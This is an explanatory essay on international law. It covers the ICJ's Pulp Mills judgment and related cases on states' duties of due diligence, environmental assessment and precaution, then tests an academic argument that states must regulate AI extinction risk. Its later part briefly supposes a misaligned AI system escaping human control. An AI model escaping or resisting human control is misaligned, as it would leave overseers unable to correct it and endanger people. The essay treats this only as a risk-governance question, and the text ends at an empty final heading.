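# The Pulp Mills judgment and states' duty to prevent cross-border harm from AI

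## The river dispute and the earlier cases behind it

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, decided *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* on 20 April 2010. The case, between Argentina and Uruguay, concerned two factories for turning wood into paper pulp, both planned for the Uruguayan bank of a river that forms their border. The Court held that Uruguay had authorised the factories without first informing and notifying Argentina, which a treaty required it to do, but did not find that Uruguay had failed in its duty to protect the river. The judges also made general statements about the care a state owes its neighbours when it permits a risky project. Some lawyers now rely on those statements to argue that states owe similar care over AI developed on their territory.

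### The mills and the treaty

The Spanish company ENCE planned the first mill near the Uruguayan town of Fray Bentos, across the river from the Argentine region of Gualeguaychú. The Finnish company Botnia planned a larger one a few kilometres downstream. The two projects came to $1.7 billion, the largest investment in Uruguay's history, according to *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010). Many Uruguayans wanted the jobs and export income. People on the Argentine side expected no economic benefit and feared for their farms and tourist trade. Protesters blockaded the bridges between the two countries.

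Argentina and Uruguay already had a treaty covering such situations, the 1975 Statute of the River Uruguay. It created a joint body, the Administrative Commission of the River Uruguay (CARU, from its Spanish initials), and set a timetable for reviewing new works, which the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010) reproduces in full. A state planning works that could affect navigation, the river's flow or its water quality must first inform CARU, which has 30 days to decide whether the plan might cause significant damage to the other state. If CARU finds that it might, or cannot decide, the planning state must notify its neighbour through CARU, with enough technical detail for the neighbour to assess the likely effects. The neighbour then has 180 days to respond. If it objects, the two governments have another 180 days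 to negotiate, and the planning state may not build in the meantime.

Uruguay did not follow this procedure. In July 2002 ENCE's promoters gave the Uruguayan environmental authority a study of the mill's likely effects. CARU asked Uruguay for a copy in October 2002 and April 2003, but received only a summary written for the general public. Uruguay issued the initial environmental authorisation on 9 October 2003 and sent Argentina the full study on 27 October. For the Botnia mill, Uruguay sent CARU no documents before authorising the project in February 2005.

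Uruguay argued that the companies themselves had told CARU about the mills, and that the two governments had agreed to deal with each other directly. The judges rejected both arguments. The treaty placed the duty to inform CARU on the state, so information from the companies could not fulfil it. The two foreign ministers had reached an "understanding" in March 2004, but it could have released Uruguay from the treaty procedure only if Uruguay had complied with the understanding's terms, and Uruguay had not. A joint technical group met twelve times between August 2005 and January 2006 without reaching agreement, and during those months Uruguay continued to authorise parts of the Botnia works.

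Argentina took the dispute to the Court on 4 May 2006. ENCE gave up its riverside site that September. Botnia kept building, and its mill began operating in November 2007, while the case was pending. By then the Court had rejected Argentina's request for an interim order suspending construction and Uruguay's request for one ending the blockades.

The ICJ can decide a dispute only if the states involved have consented. Argentina and Uruguay had consented in Article 60 of the 1975 Statute, which allows either party to submit to the Court any dispute about the treaty's "interpretation or application" that direct negotiations cannot settle. Both governments agreed that Article 60 gave the Court jurisdiction, but the article covered only disputes about the Statute. It therefore excluded Argentina's complaints about noise, bad smells and the look of the mill, as well as its claims under separate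 conventions on wetlands, biodiversity and toxic chemicals. The Court could use wider international law to interpret the Statute, but could find Uruguay in breach only of the Statute itself.

### The outcome

The International Court of Justice's press release, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), reports that the judges found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations to inform CARU, notify Argentina and negotiate before authorising construction. Gilas notes that the one vote against came from Judge ad hoc Torres Bernárdez, whom Uruguay had appointed for the case. By eleven votes to three, the judges found that Uruguay had not breached its substantive obligations to protect the river by managing soil and woodland so as not to spoil the water, coordinating measures to protect the ecological balance, and preventing pollution. They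 unanimously rejected all other submissions.

Argentina, as the state making the claim, had to prove its allegations of pollution. The judges found "no conclusive evidence in the record" that Uruguay had taken too little care or that the mill's discharges had harmed the river since it opened, but they did not declare the mill harmless.

Argentina asked the Court to order the mill demolished. The Court refused, and held that its declaration that Uruguay had broken the treaty was sufficient "satisfaction", the legal term for redress by acknowledging a wrong. It reasoned that the ban on building had ended when negotiations failed on 3 February 2006, and that Uruguay could then build at its own risk. Because Uruguay had also breached no substantive obligation, the Court found no grounds for demolition or for compensation for lost tourism and farm income. It also saw no special reason to order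 Uruguay to guarantee that it would follow the procedure in future.

Uruguay lost on procedure by a wide margin but kept its mill. The judgment establishes that a state must answer for breaching its procedural duties whether or not any damage follows. It also suggests that a state may face little more than a public finding against it for skipping these duties, at least where the neighbour cannot prove harm.

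### The legal vocabulary

Treaties bind only the states that join them, and few neighbouring states have one as detailed as the 1975 Statute. Other states' duties depend on customary international law, the rules that bind states without a treaty because states generally follow them and accept them as law.

One of these is the no-harm rule, which says that a state may not use its territory, or let others use it, in ways that injure other states. Environmental law has developed a more specific version, the duty of prevention, under which a state must act with due diligence to prevent significant environmental harm across its borders. Lawyers use the term "state of origin" for the state that has the risky activity on its territory or under its control. In the pulp mills case, that was Uruguay.

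Due diligence is a level of care, judged by what the state could reasonably do with the knowledge and means it had. A duty of due diligence is an obligation of conduct, which means the state must make the required effort but does not promise a result. If a government sets sound limits on a factory's discharges, inspects the factory and punishes violations, it may have met its obligation even if a freak accident poisons the river. A government that never inspected anything may have breached it even if the river stays clean.

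Two more terms describe what care might involve before any harm occurs. An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study, made before a project begins, of the harm it may do to the environment. CARU repeatedly asked Uruguay for one. The precautionary approach is the idea that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Argentina argued unsuccessfully that this approach required Uruguay to prove the mill was safe.

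All of this vocabulary predates the pulp mills dispute, and much of it goes back to two disputes from the 1930s and 1940s, one about smoke and the other about naval mines.

### Trail Smelter

A private company smelted lead and zinc at Trail, British Columbia, Canada, in a gorge of the Columbia River about seven miles from the United States. Sulphur dioxide from the smelter drifted down the valley into Washington State. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the fumes damaged trees, soil and crops there.

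Under a 1935 convention between the two governments, which opens the United Nations' *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)* (1941), Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for all damage before 1932. The governments left the remaining questions to a tribunal of three jurists: an American, a Canadian and a Belgian chairman. The tribunal had to decide whether the smelter had caused damage from 1932 on and what Canada should pay for it, whether the smelter should be required to stop causing damage, and what controls it should operate under.

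The arbitrators toured the valley, inspected the plant and spent much of 1937 hearing evidence. In April 1938 they awarded the United States $78,000 for further damage to land. They thought their data were too poor to set permanent rules for the smelter, so they imposed a temporary regime while the study of its fumes continued.

In its final award, in March 1941, the tribunal found no new damage since its previous award, but it still ordered the smelter not to cause any in Washington State. It also placed the smelter under a permanent "regime or measure of control" (*Judicial Decisions Involving Questions of International Law*, 1941). The regime required instruments to track the weather and the gas, and it capped the plant's hourly sulphur emissions at levels that varied with the season and the state of the air. If damage still occurred, the United States would receive an indemnity.

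Later lawyers remember the 1941 award mostly for one sentence, in which the tribunal held that no state has the right to use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes fumes to injure another state's territory or the people or property there. This rule applies only when the case is "of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury.

### Corfu Channel

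On 22 October 1946, four British warships sailed north through the channel between the Greek island of Corfu and the Albanian coast. The Royal Navy had swept the route for mines in 1944 and checked it again in 1945. In Albanian waters, the destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, and the *Volage* struck another while towing her. The United Kingdom counted 44 dead, while the International Court of Justice's summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), gives 45. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the same channel.

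Nobody could show who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949) recounts that the United Kingdom hardly pursued its claim that Albania had laid them, since Albania had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats. It put more effort into arguing that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's help or consent, and produced a former Yugoslav officer who said he had seen the ships loading mines. The Court found this evidence too weak for so serious a charge. The United Kingdom's remaining argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them.

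The Court reasoned that a state's control of its territory does not by itself prove that the state knew, or ought to have known, of an unlawful act committed there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But because that control is exclusive, a foreign victim can rarely obtain direct evidence. The victim may therefore rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences "leave no room for reasonable doubt".

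The circumstantial evidence that Albania knew about the minefield was strong. Albania had been watching the channel closely for months, and its shore battery had fired towards British cruisers in May. After the minesweeping, it protested to the United Nations about the British ships but did not complain about the minefield, which would be odd if others had mined its waters without its consent. It also opened no inquiry. The Court's naval experts estimated that the minelayers had needed two to two and a half hours and at one point must have passed within about 500 metres of the shore. At the site, the experts sent out a blacked-out motor ship on a moonless night. Observers at one of the Albanian look-out posts saw the ship, and could hear its engine from 1,800 metres away. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge.

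The Court held that Albania had a duty to warn ships because it knew about the mines. It based this duty partly on "elementary considerations of humanity" and the freedom of shipping, and partly on every state's duty not to "allow knowingly its territory to be used" in ways that violate another state's rights. Even if the mines had been laid only the night before, Albania had time to give a warning, because a look-out had reported the approaching squadron almost two hours before the first explosion. Albania did nothing, and the Court found it responsible and liable to pay compensation by eleven votes to five.

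### Two precedents and their limits

Both cases decided less than their most famous sentences suggest. An encyclopedia entry, *Trail Smelter Arbitration*, calls the smelter dispute the first decision to recognise international liability for damage to another nation where no existing treaty had created an obligation to prevent it. That is fair for the years of pollution, but there was a treaty by the time the arbitrators sat. The tribunal wrote that Canada had "assumed by the Convention an international responsibility" for the damage. The convention also required the arbitrators to apply American law and practice alongside international law. The harm had also already happened. The tribunal imposed controls to limit future damage, but the plant's fumes had a long and well-documented record, so it never had to say what a state owes its neighbours when a new project might cause harm.

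Corfu Channel also reached its final form through a special agreement, but that agreement asked the Court whether Albania was responsible and conceded nothing. The word "knowingly" limits the precedent. Albania knew of a particular minefield in a particular channel, and its own counsel accepted that it would be responsible if it had known in time to warn the ships. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether a state is responsible when it is ignorant because it never looked. They did write that a state cannot answer a complaint merely by pleading ignorance, and may have to explain how it used its means of inquiry. But that explanation comes after the event, and neither case required a state to investigate the dangers of an activity before allowing it to begin.

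## What the Court required of states, and how later rulings extended it

In Pulp Mills, the Court went further than in the two older cases and required states to assess risky projects in advance. The judges were interpreting the 1975 Statute, but they worded some passages broadly enough that they could apply to any border. The Court has since built on those passages in a dispute about another river and in an opinion on climate change.

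### Prevention

The ICJ stated the duty of prevention in paragraph 101, while explaining why Uruguay had to inform CARU about the mills. The judges wrote that prevention is a customary rule that originates in the due diligence a state owes in its own territory. They quoted the Corfu Channel sentence about "knowingly" allowing harmful uses of territory and concluded that a state is "thus" obliged to use "all the means at its disposal" to keep activities under its jurisdiction from significantly damaging another state's environment. This duty goes well beyond the Corfu Channel sentence, because a duty to use all available means can bind even a government that does not yet know of any danger.

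In paragraph 197, the Court made the duty more concrete by interpreting Article 41 of the Statute, in which both countries undertook to prevent pollution of the river. Due diligence under that article means adopting appropriate rules, enforcing them with "a certain level of vigilance", and supervising public and private operators, for example by monitoring them. A state that fails to enforce its rules against a private company is responsible for that failure. In paragraph 187, on Article 36, the Court held that a duty to adopt and enforce measures is an obligation of conduct. Argentina had argued that Articles 36 and 41 both imposed obligations of result.

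Strictly, the Court was only interpreting a treaty between Argentina and Uruguay in paragraph 197. It gave the paragraph a wider role in its 2025 advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, by citing it as an account of what customary law requires. An advisory opinion is a court's non-binding answer to a legal question put by an authorised body, in this case the UN General Assembly. The Court also rejected an argument that the duty of prevention covers only direct cross-border harm and so cannot apply to a cumulative, worldwide process, and it held that the duty extends to global environmental concerns. It had already said in a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that states must respect the environment in areas beyond national control.

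In paragraph 138, the Court described the standard of due diligence for the climate system as "stringent". What due diligence requires normally depends on a state's circumstances, but the Court thought it could set a general standard here because science had "indisputably established" the risk, which was urgent and threatened every state. A lawyer who wants to apply the "stringent" standard to another hazard would have to show something comparable. Under paragraph 275, the more probable and the more serious the possible harm, the more care a state must take, and this rule is easier to apply to other hazards.

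In paragraphs 280 to 300 the Court listed the elements that determine the level of care. A state needs laws, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism, and must keep them working. It must actively seek the scientific information it needs to judge how likely and how serious the harm is, and the standard can rise as knowledge improves. If readily available technology can address a risk, the Court expects the state to use it. Current international standards, including non-binding ones, also affect the level of care. States with ample resources must do more than poor ones, and a state's obligations grow with its economy, but limited means do not excuse a state altogether. The other elements are precaution, risk assessment, and notifying and consulting other states. The Court did not rank the elements and admitted that applying them "may be a complex operation", so two governments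 could accept them all and still disagree about how much regulation is required.

The Court held in paragraph 428 that a state commits a wrongful act when it fails to regulate private companies' emissions with due diligence. This answered some participants' objection that states are not responsible for what those companies emit. An injured state may hold each wrongdoing state responsible separately, even when many states contributed to the same damage. Because the Court held that states owe their climate duties to the whole international community, even an uninjured state may demand that a breach stop, though it cannot claim reparation for itself.

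### Environmental impact assessment

Argentina and Uruguay agreed that the Botnia mill had needed an EIA but disagreed about what it had to contain. The ICJ first read the requirement into the Statute's duty to protect the river, reasoning that the meaning of treaty terms can evolve with international law. It then went beyond the treaty, writing in paragraph 204 that states had accepted the practice so widely that an EIA "may now be considered a requirement under general international law". The requirement applies to planned industrial activities that risk causing significant harm across a border, in particular to a shared resource. A state that plans works liable to affect the river without carrying out an EIA has not exercised due diligence.

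Under paragraph 205, the study must be done before the project goes ahead. Once operations begin, the project's effects must be monitored, if necessary for as long as the project lasts.

The same paragraph leaves a large gap because it sets no minimum content for an EIA. Argentina wanted the Court to measure Uruguay's study against the 1991 Espoo Convention, a treaty on cross-border assessments, and a set of principles that UNEP issued in 1987. The judges answered that neither country had joined the convention, that the UNEP principles were non-binding and set no minimum content, and that general international law did not specify any either. Each state therefore decides what an EIA must cover, taking into account the project's size and nature, its likely harm, and the need to carry out the study with due diligence.

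This freedom affected how the Court treated Argentina's complaints. When Argentina objected that Uruguay had not examined alternative sites, the Court accepted a later study for the International Finance Corporation, a lender to the project, which showed that Botnia had evaluated four locations in 2003. Argentina also claimed that international law obliged Uruguay to consult the people the mill might affect. The judges found no such obligation in the texts Argentina relied on, and added that Uruguay had consulted people on both banks anyway, including at a public hearing that drew 138 written submissions. A token study would presumably fail the due diligence test, but the Court did not say what would count as one.

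Five years later the Court returned to the subject in two joined cases about the San Juan River, which forms part of the border between Nicaragua and Costa Rica. Nicaragua had begun dredging the river in October 2010 to improve navigation. Two months later Costa Rica started building a road that follows the river for 108.2 kilometres. Each country accused the other of failing to assess the environmental effects.

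Neither project was a factory, so the Court had to decide whether the duty extended beyond "industrial" activity. In paragraph 104 of the ICJ's *Judgment of 16 December 2015* (2015), it held that the underlying principle applies to any proposed activity that may have a significant adverse impact across a border. It also held that before starting an activity that could harm a neighbour's environment, a state must check whether there is a risk of significant cross-border harm. If there is, the state must carry out an EIA. If the EIA confirms the risk, the state must notify the neighbour and consult it in good faith, where that is necessary to work out how to prevent or reduce the harm.

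The Court concluded at the first step that the dredging posed no risk of significant cross-border harm, so Nicaragua owed Costa Rica neither an EIA nor a notification. A 2006 Nicaraguan study of effects on Nicaragua's own environment had also stated that the programme would not significantly affect the flow of the Colorado River, the branch on the Costa Rican side. Experts for both countries later agreed. The judges relied partly on expert evidence from the trial, years after the work had begun. They did not say how thorough a preliminary check must be, and it is unclear whether a state that made no check would be in breach if its project later proved harmless.

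According to *Construction of a Road in Costa Rica along the San Juan River* (2015), the ICJ's press release on the judgment, the judges found that the road carried a risk of significant harm and held unanimously that Costa Rica had broken its duty to carry out an environmental impact assessment (EIA). Costa Rica had pleaded an emergency on the border, but it declared that emergency only after work had started, and the road reached only part of the area concerned. The ICJ found no emergency that justified building at once, so it did not decide whether a real one could excuse a state from the duty. Costa Rica had also produced studies in 2012, 2013 and 2015, but they assessed damage from stretches already built, while an EIA must evaluate future risk.

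Nicaragua gained little from winning this point. Sediment from the road made up at most 2 per cent of the river's load, and Nicaragua failed to prove significant harm, so its remedy was a declaration that Costa Rica had acted wrongfully. The Court also declined to decide whether Costa Rica should have notified and consulted Nicaragua, because that depended on an assessment Costa Rica had never done. A state that skips the assessment can therefore avoid a ruling on whether it had to notify and consult its neighbour.

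In its 2025 opinion, the ICJ described the EIA for industrial projects as one expression of "a more general rule requiring the assessment of risks to the environment". The form of the assessment may depend on the nature of the risk. For greenhouse gases, states may use general procedures that cover many activities, but should still assess particularly significant projects individually, using the best available science. The Court repeated that each state determines the specific content of its assessments.

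### Precaution

Argentina argued that precaution obliged Uruguay to prove the mill safe or, alternatively, that the Statute placed an equal burden of proof on both sides. The ICJ rejected both arguments in paragraph 164. It wrote that a precautionary approach "may be relevant" to interpreting and applying the Statute but does not reverse the burden of proof. The Court did not say whether precaution is part of customary law or how it might affect the interpretation of the Statute.

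Judge Cançado Trindade (2010) objected to that silence in his separate opinion. He voted with the majority and accepted that the evidence supported the result, but regretted the "unfortunate overlooking of the general principles of law". Both governments had invoked such principles, including prevention and precaution, and he could not understand why his colleagues had examined the mill's discharges so diligently but hardly considered the principles. He wrote that he was more inclined to dwell on legal principles than on chemical substances.

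Article 38 of the Court's Statute lists general principles of law as a source of international law, alongside treaties and custom. Cançado Trindade argued that these principles are independent of the other two sources, so a judge may apply one without first showing that a treaty contains it or that states follow it as custom. If precaution is such a principle, Argentina did not need to find it in the river treaty.

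The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which hears disputes under the UN's main treaty on the oceans, took a firmer position in a February 2011 advisory opinion on deep seabed activities. It concluded that precaution is an integral part of due diligence, and that a state falls short of due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications" of risk. In its 2024 opinion on climate change, the tribunal said that whether a risk is significant depends on the probability or foreseeability of harm combined with its severity. An unlikely harm could therefore be a significant risk if it would be severe enough.

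The ICJ adopted both positions in 2025. In paragraph 294 it agreed with the 2011 passage, just after saying that scientific uncertainty should not lead states to refrain from or delay preventive action. This moves the law some way from Corfu Channel, because a government no longer has to know of a danger before it must act. It must also look for the relevant science, so it cannot safely remain ignorant. However, the Court gave Cançado Trindade only part of what he had asked for. It classed precaution as a principle that guides how other rules are interpreted, and said that it guides states "where applicable".

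The Court also left its 2010 ruling on the burden of proof unchanged. A claimant relying on precaution would still have to show that there were plausible indications of risk and that the state disregarded them, though that should be easier than proving actual damage. But the 2025 opinion puts the burden on states outside the climate treaties to show that their policies and practices conform with their customary duties.

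### Proof

The burden of proof stayed with Argentina, but the ICJ said in paragraph 163 that Uruguay should cooperate by providing any relevant evidence it had. Argentina objected that Uruguay had much greater access to the facts about the mill's discharges. The judges saw no disadvantage, because Argentina had gathered plenty of data itself and could consult Uruguay's.

Several of Argentina's claims failed because the river was already polluted. Phosphorus exceeded Uruguay's water quality limit, but the mill contributed about 15 tonnes in 2008 of the roughly 19,000 tonnes that entered the river each year, and Uruguay was taking steps to offset the mill's share. Phenolic substances, another group of pollutants, had exceeded CARU's limit long before the mill opened. Argentina blamed the mill for an algal bloom on 4 February 2009, while Uruguay suggested that sewage from carnival visitors to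 Gualeguaychú had more likely caused it. The Court held only that Argentina had not established that the mill caused the bloom.

Other claims rested on thin or mistaken evidence. At the hearings, Argentina alleged that dissolved oxygen had fallen to 3.8 milligrams per litre, below the required 5.6. It took the figure from a Uruguayan report that used the word "oxidabilidad", which according to Uruguay means oxygen demand. Argentina's own scientists had described oxygen levels as normal for the river. To show that dioxins were rising, Argentina pointed to a single contaminated fish of a highly migratory species.

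The mill exceeded a limit at least once, on 9 January 2008, when its wastewater contained 13 milligrams per litre of chlorinated organic compounds instead of the permitted 6. But the permit allowed averaging over a year, and the judges would not find a breach without convincing evidence of "a more enduring problem". Argentina and Botnia also submitted competing computer models of the river's flow. Argentina's was three-dimensional and used about a year of sonar measurements, while Botnia's was two-dimensional. The Court saw no need to decide which was scientifically sounder. It assumed that CARU had considered the river's capacity to absorb waste when setting its water quality standards, and asked whether the mill had broken them.

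The *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma* (2010) called this handling of the science methodologically flawed. Some of the scientists had addressed the Court as members of the two governments' legal teams, so the other side could not cross-examine them. The majority said that it would have preferred them to appear as expert witnesses, but went on to decide the facts itself. The two dissenters thought that the Court should have appointed its own experts or had the parties' experts cross-examined. They said that they could not assess either side's evidence without such help, and they did not conclude that the mill had polluted the river.

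Judge Yusuf (2010) made a similar criticism in a declaration. The Court can order an inquiry or an expert opinion, and he saw no practical difficulty in doing so for the River Uruguay. An independent report would also have given both governments more confidence in the Court's technical findings. McDermott argued in a law journal comment, *International Environmental Disputes and the Need for Court-Commissioned Independent Experts*, that the Court had relied on contested submissions and failed to verify all the potential harms. These criticisms are hard to answer, because a finding that a claimant has not proved its case carries less weight when the judges have declined to seek expert evidence that might have settled the matter.

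The practice has changed somewhat since. In the San Juan cases, some of the specialists testified as experts, as the majority had recommended in 2010, but the ICJ again declined to examine the rival scientific estimates in detail. It relied on the 2 per cent figure, which Nicaragua had not contested. Völkerrechtsblog's *On the Science Coloured Glasses of the ICJ* describes a sharper break in the 2025 climate opinion, where the Court no longer treated scientific evidence as a nuisance to avoid. But the judges had an easier task there, because they could draw on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which they regarded as the best available science, and did not have to choose between two governments' experts on a disputed point.

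The ICJ also wrote in paragraph 433 of its 2025 opinion that a claimant can establish that a state broke its duty without showing that the breach caused any damage. Reparation, however, requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. The Court thought this test flexible enough for climate claims, while accepting that the causal link is more tenuous in those claims than in cases of local pollution.

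## The argument that states must regulate AI risk

The ICJ has never applied these duties to AI. Lawyers who think that they apply reason roughly as follows:

1. AI developed or used on one state's territory can seriously harm people in other states.
2. The state of origin can foresee that risk.
3. A state must act with due diligence against foreseeable risks of serious cross-border harm from activities on its territory.
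4. So a state with AI developers on its territory must assess the risks of their work and regulate it.

The first two premises are factual claims, while the third is a legal claim that the Court has accepted only in part. The Corfu Channel rule covers any violation of another state's rights, but it concerns a state that "knowingly" allows the harm. The duty of prevention in Pulp Mills covers dangers that a government has not yet looked into, but the Court has stated it only for the environment. The argument for AI needs a duty that covers both harm outside the environment and dangers that a government has not yet looked into, and the Court has not combined the two rules in this way.

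*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument and avoids this gap. It starts from the precautionary approach and uses the human right to life to argue for a duty to regulate. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden are law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and they write about only one harm, human extinction.

### Precaution as a general principle

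Druzin and colleagues divide the danger into two problems. The control problem is how to control a system more intelligent than people, and the alignment problem is how to make such a system pursue the goals its makers intended. The worst case is losing control of a misaligned system, and they think humanity may get only one chance to avoid it. They do not say that losing control is likely. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. But they add that most experts who warn of extinction consider the risk unclear rather than high.

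This makes the second premise harder to satisfy. Scientists agree that some dangers exist and disagree only about their probability, but with extinction by AI, they disagree about whether the danger exists at all. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty "shall not be used" to justify delaying "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage.

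The Rio Declaration is about the environment and is not a treaty, so they argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law, which would bind states even without a treaty on AI. As evidence, they list environmental treaties on climate, air pollution, the sea and biodiversity, and agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety that are partly or wholly concerned with human health. They also point out that the Rio Declaration puts human beings "at the centre of concerns" and that its 1972 predecessor, the Stockholm Declaration, mentioned the right to life. They reason that if states developed precaution to protect people, it should also protect people from AI.

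### Pulp Mills in a footnote

Druzin and colleagues cite Pulp Mills only once, in note 128, when discussing a strong form of precaution under which anyone who wants to carry out a hazardous activity must first prove it safe. They concede that this reading "has not yet received sufficient international support", and in the note they quote paragraph 164, where the ICJ refused to let precaution reverse the burden of proof. They do not cite the Court's holdings on prevention, due diligence and EIAs, which would have helped their argument more.

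Druzin and colleagues still argue for reversing the burden of proof. The World Charter for Nature, a 1982 General Assembly resolution, advises against activities whose possible harm is not fully understood. Under a 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic, states that wanted to remain free to dump certain radioactive wastes at sea had to report studies showing that it would be harmless. In 1995 Judge Weeramantry, dissenting when the ICJ declined to reopen a case about French nuclear tests, observed that the party causing a threat may hold most of the information about it. Druzin and colleagues find it equally "logical" to put the burden on AI developers, and say that states should not authorise AI products until the possible harms, including any threat to human existence, are fully understood.

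This contradicts Pulp Mills less than it seems to. The ICJ was deciding which of two governments had to prove pollution in court, whereas Druzin and colleagues are discussing what a company must show a regulator before selling a product. Any state can write such a requirement into its own law, as many do for medicines. It is harder to find a rule of international law that obliges states to do so. The charter is non-binding, the convention's reporting requirement covers only certain radioactive wastes, and Weeramantry was in the minority. His point about information also resembles one that failed to persuade the Court in 2010, Argentina's complaint that Uruguay had better access to the facts about the mill.

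Taken literally, the proposal would also stop most advanced AI, because Druzin and colleagues themselves write that designers cannot predict what their systems will do.

### Beyond the environment and health

Extending precaution to AI is one of the two weakest steps in the argument, and Druzin and colleagues supply much of the evidence against it in their own footnotes. They quote the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who wrote in 2007 that in general international law the reach of precaution "is restricted to the environment". They also quote two World Trade Organization (WTO) rulings. In a 1998 dispute over hormones in meat, the WTO's Appellate Body said that the principle, at least outside environmental law, "still awaits authoritative formulation". In 2006 a WTO panel said that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law in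 any field.

Druzin and colleagues do not answer these objections in the text. They rely instead on a leading textbook by Philippe Sands, Jacqueline Peel and others, who find that precaution plays a role outside the environmental field.

The 2006 statement is now out of date in one respect, because the law of the sea tribunal's opinions of 2011 and 2024 and the ICJ's climate opinion of 2025 give precaution far more standing than it had then. But those opinions dealt with seabed mining and the climate, so they do not remove Trouwborst's limit. Trouwborst does accept precaution, and Druzin and colleagues quote the same 2007 article for the view that states "must" act on reasonable grounds for concern about serious environmental harm, even when the science is uncertain.

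Their examples from outside the environment come mostly from treaties and European Union law. The WTO's food safety agreement expressly allows provisional measures when the evidence is insufficient, and a European Union court has called precaution a general principle of EU law that also covers health and consumer safety. These examples are as consistent with states accepting precaution one field at a time as with states accepting it everywhere, and states have not clearly accepted it for AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which Druzin and colleagues describe as the first binding treaty on AI risks, requires its parties to assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban, but, as they note, it does not specifically address extinction.

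The history of the Rio and Stockholm declarations explains why states wanted a precautionary rule for the environment. Applying the rule to other dangers would serve the same purpose, but that is not evidence that states accepted it for those dangers.

### Permission and obligation

The other weak step is the later one, from precaution to a duty to regulate. Even where precaution applies, it may only permit a state to regulate. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge this reading and quote the late ICJ judge James Crawford, who wrote in his textbook that precaution can imply that regulation "is justified" without clear evidence of a particular risk.

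The trade cases they cite support only this permissive reading. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body held in 2001 that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. The EU's Court of Justice has likewise allowed restrictions when studies were inconclusive. These cases all challenged measures that authorities had already taken. The rulings would help a government defend restrictions on risky AI products against a trade complaint, but would not help a neighbour complaining that the government had done nothing.

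Druzin and colleagues first cite the words "shall not" in the Rio Declaration as evidence that precaution obliges states to act. But those words only bar states from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse, so they do not cover a government that leaves AI unregulated because it fears falling behind a rival. Druzin and colleagues also cite Cançado Trindade, who wrote in a commentary on the declaration that precaution could "potentially" be an obligation to act.

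Their better support comes from rulings in which courts did require action. One is the law of the sea tribunal's 2011 passage on plausible indications of risk, but the states concerned already had a treaty duty to supervise the mining companies they sponsored. EU judges, applying EU law, have held that authorities must act once they learn of serious scientific information that a new product may endanger health. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), a case about the right to private and family life, the European Court of Human Rights drew on precaution when it found that Romania had failed to evaluate certain industrial risks seriously or inform the public.

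In each of these cases the state already had a duty, and precaution affected how much evidence was needed before the state had to act. This fits the ICJ's 2025 description of precaution as a guide to interpreting other rules. The argument therefore depends on an existing duty that covers AI, and Druzin and colleagues find one in the right to life.

### The right to life

The right to life appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and in regional treaties, and Druzin and colleagues also treat it as customary law. It forbids states to kill arbitrarily and obliges them to protect people's lives from others, including by regulating companies. The duty to protect matters more here because private companies develop much of the most advanced AI, and international human rights law does not bind them directly.

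This second duty extends beyond the environment. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, interpreted the right to life in its 2019 General Comment 36 and listed gun violence, traffic accidents and disease among the threats that may require action. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to a natural disaster, so the threat need not come from a person. Druzin and colleagues conclude that the duty would cover even an AI system that had escaped human control.

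Druzin and colleagues then extend the duty to people in other countries. In a 2017 advisory opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad caused by activities that originate in their territory. Druzin and colleagues say this principle "clearly" applies to AI, which is too confident, because the opinion concerned environmental damage and the European Court of Human Rights has been more restrictive. In *Duarte Agostinho*, a climate case decided in 2024, the European Court refused to hold that people living abroad fell within a state's jurisdiction because of that state's emissions.

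The remaining question is how much evidence of danger triggers the duty. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of "a real and immediate risk" to a particular person's life. A disputed future catastrophe would hardly meet that test. Druzin and colleagues reply that the duty has since broadened. General Comment 36 requires due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable" threats, even if nobody dies, and endorses the precautionary approach for environmental threats to life. The European Court has also applied the duty to dangerous activities, such as a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes, before any harm occurred.

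These precedents show that a threat need not be imminent, but they do not fully support the argument. A reservoir can clearly flood the houses below it, even if no one knows whether or when it will, but experts still dispute whether AI could cause human extinction. Druzin and colleagues also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered threats to life from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. The Committee found no breach of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders.

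If the duty applies, a state must keep assessing the risk and set up a legal framework for licensing, operating and supervising the activity. It must also provide remedies and hold those at fault accountable. But states have some freedom to choose the means, and Druzin and colleagues leave the specific forms of AI regulation to later work. A government with a fairly light licensing scheme could therefore accept their whole argument and claim that it already complies.

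### Costs and benefits

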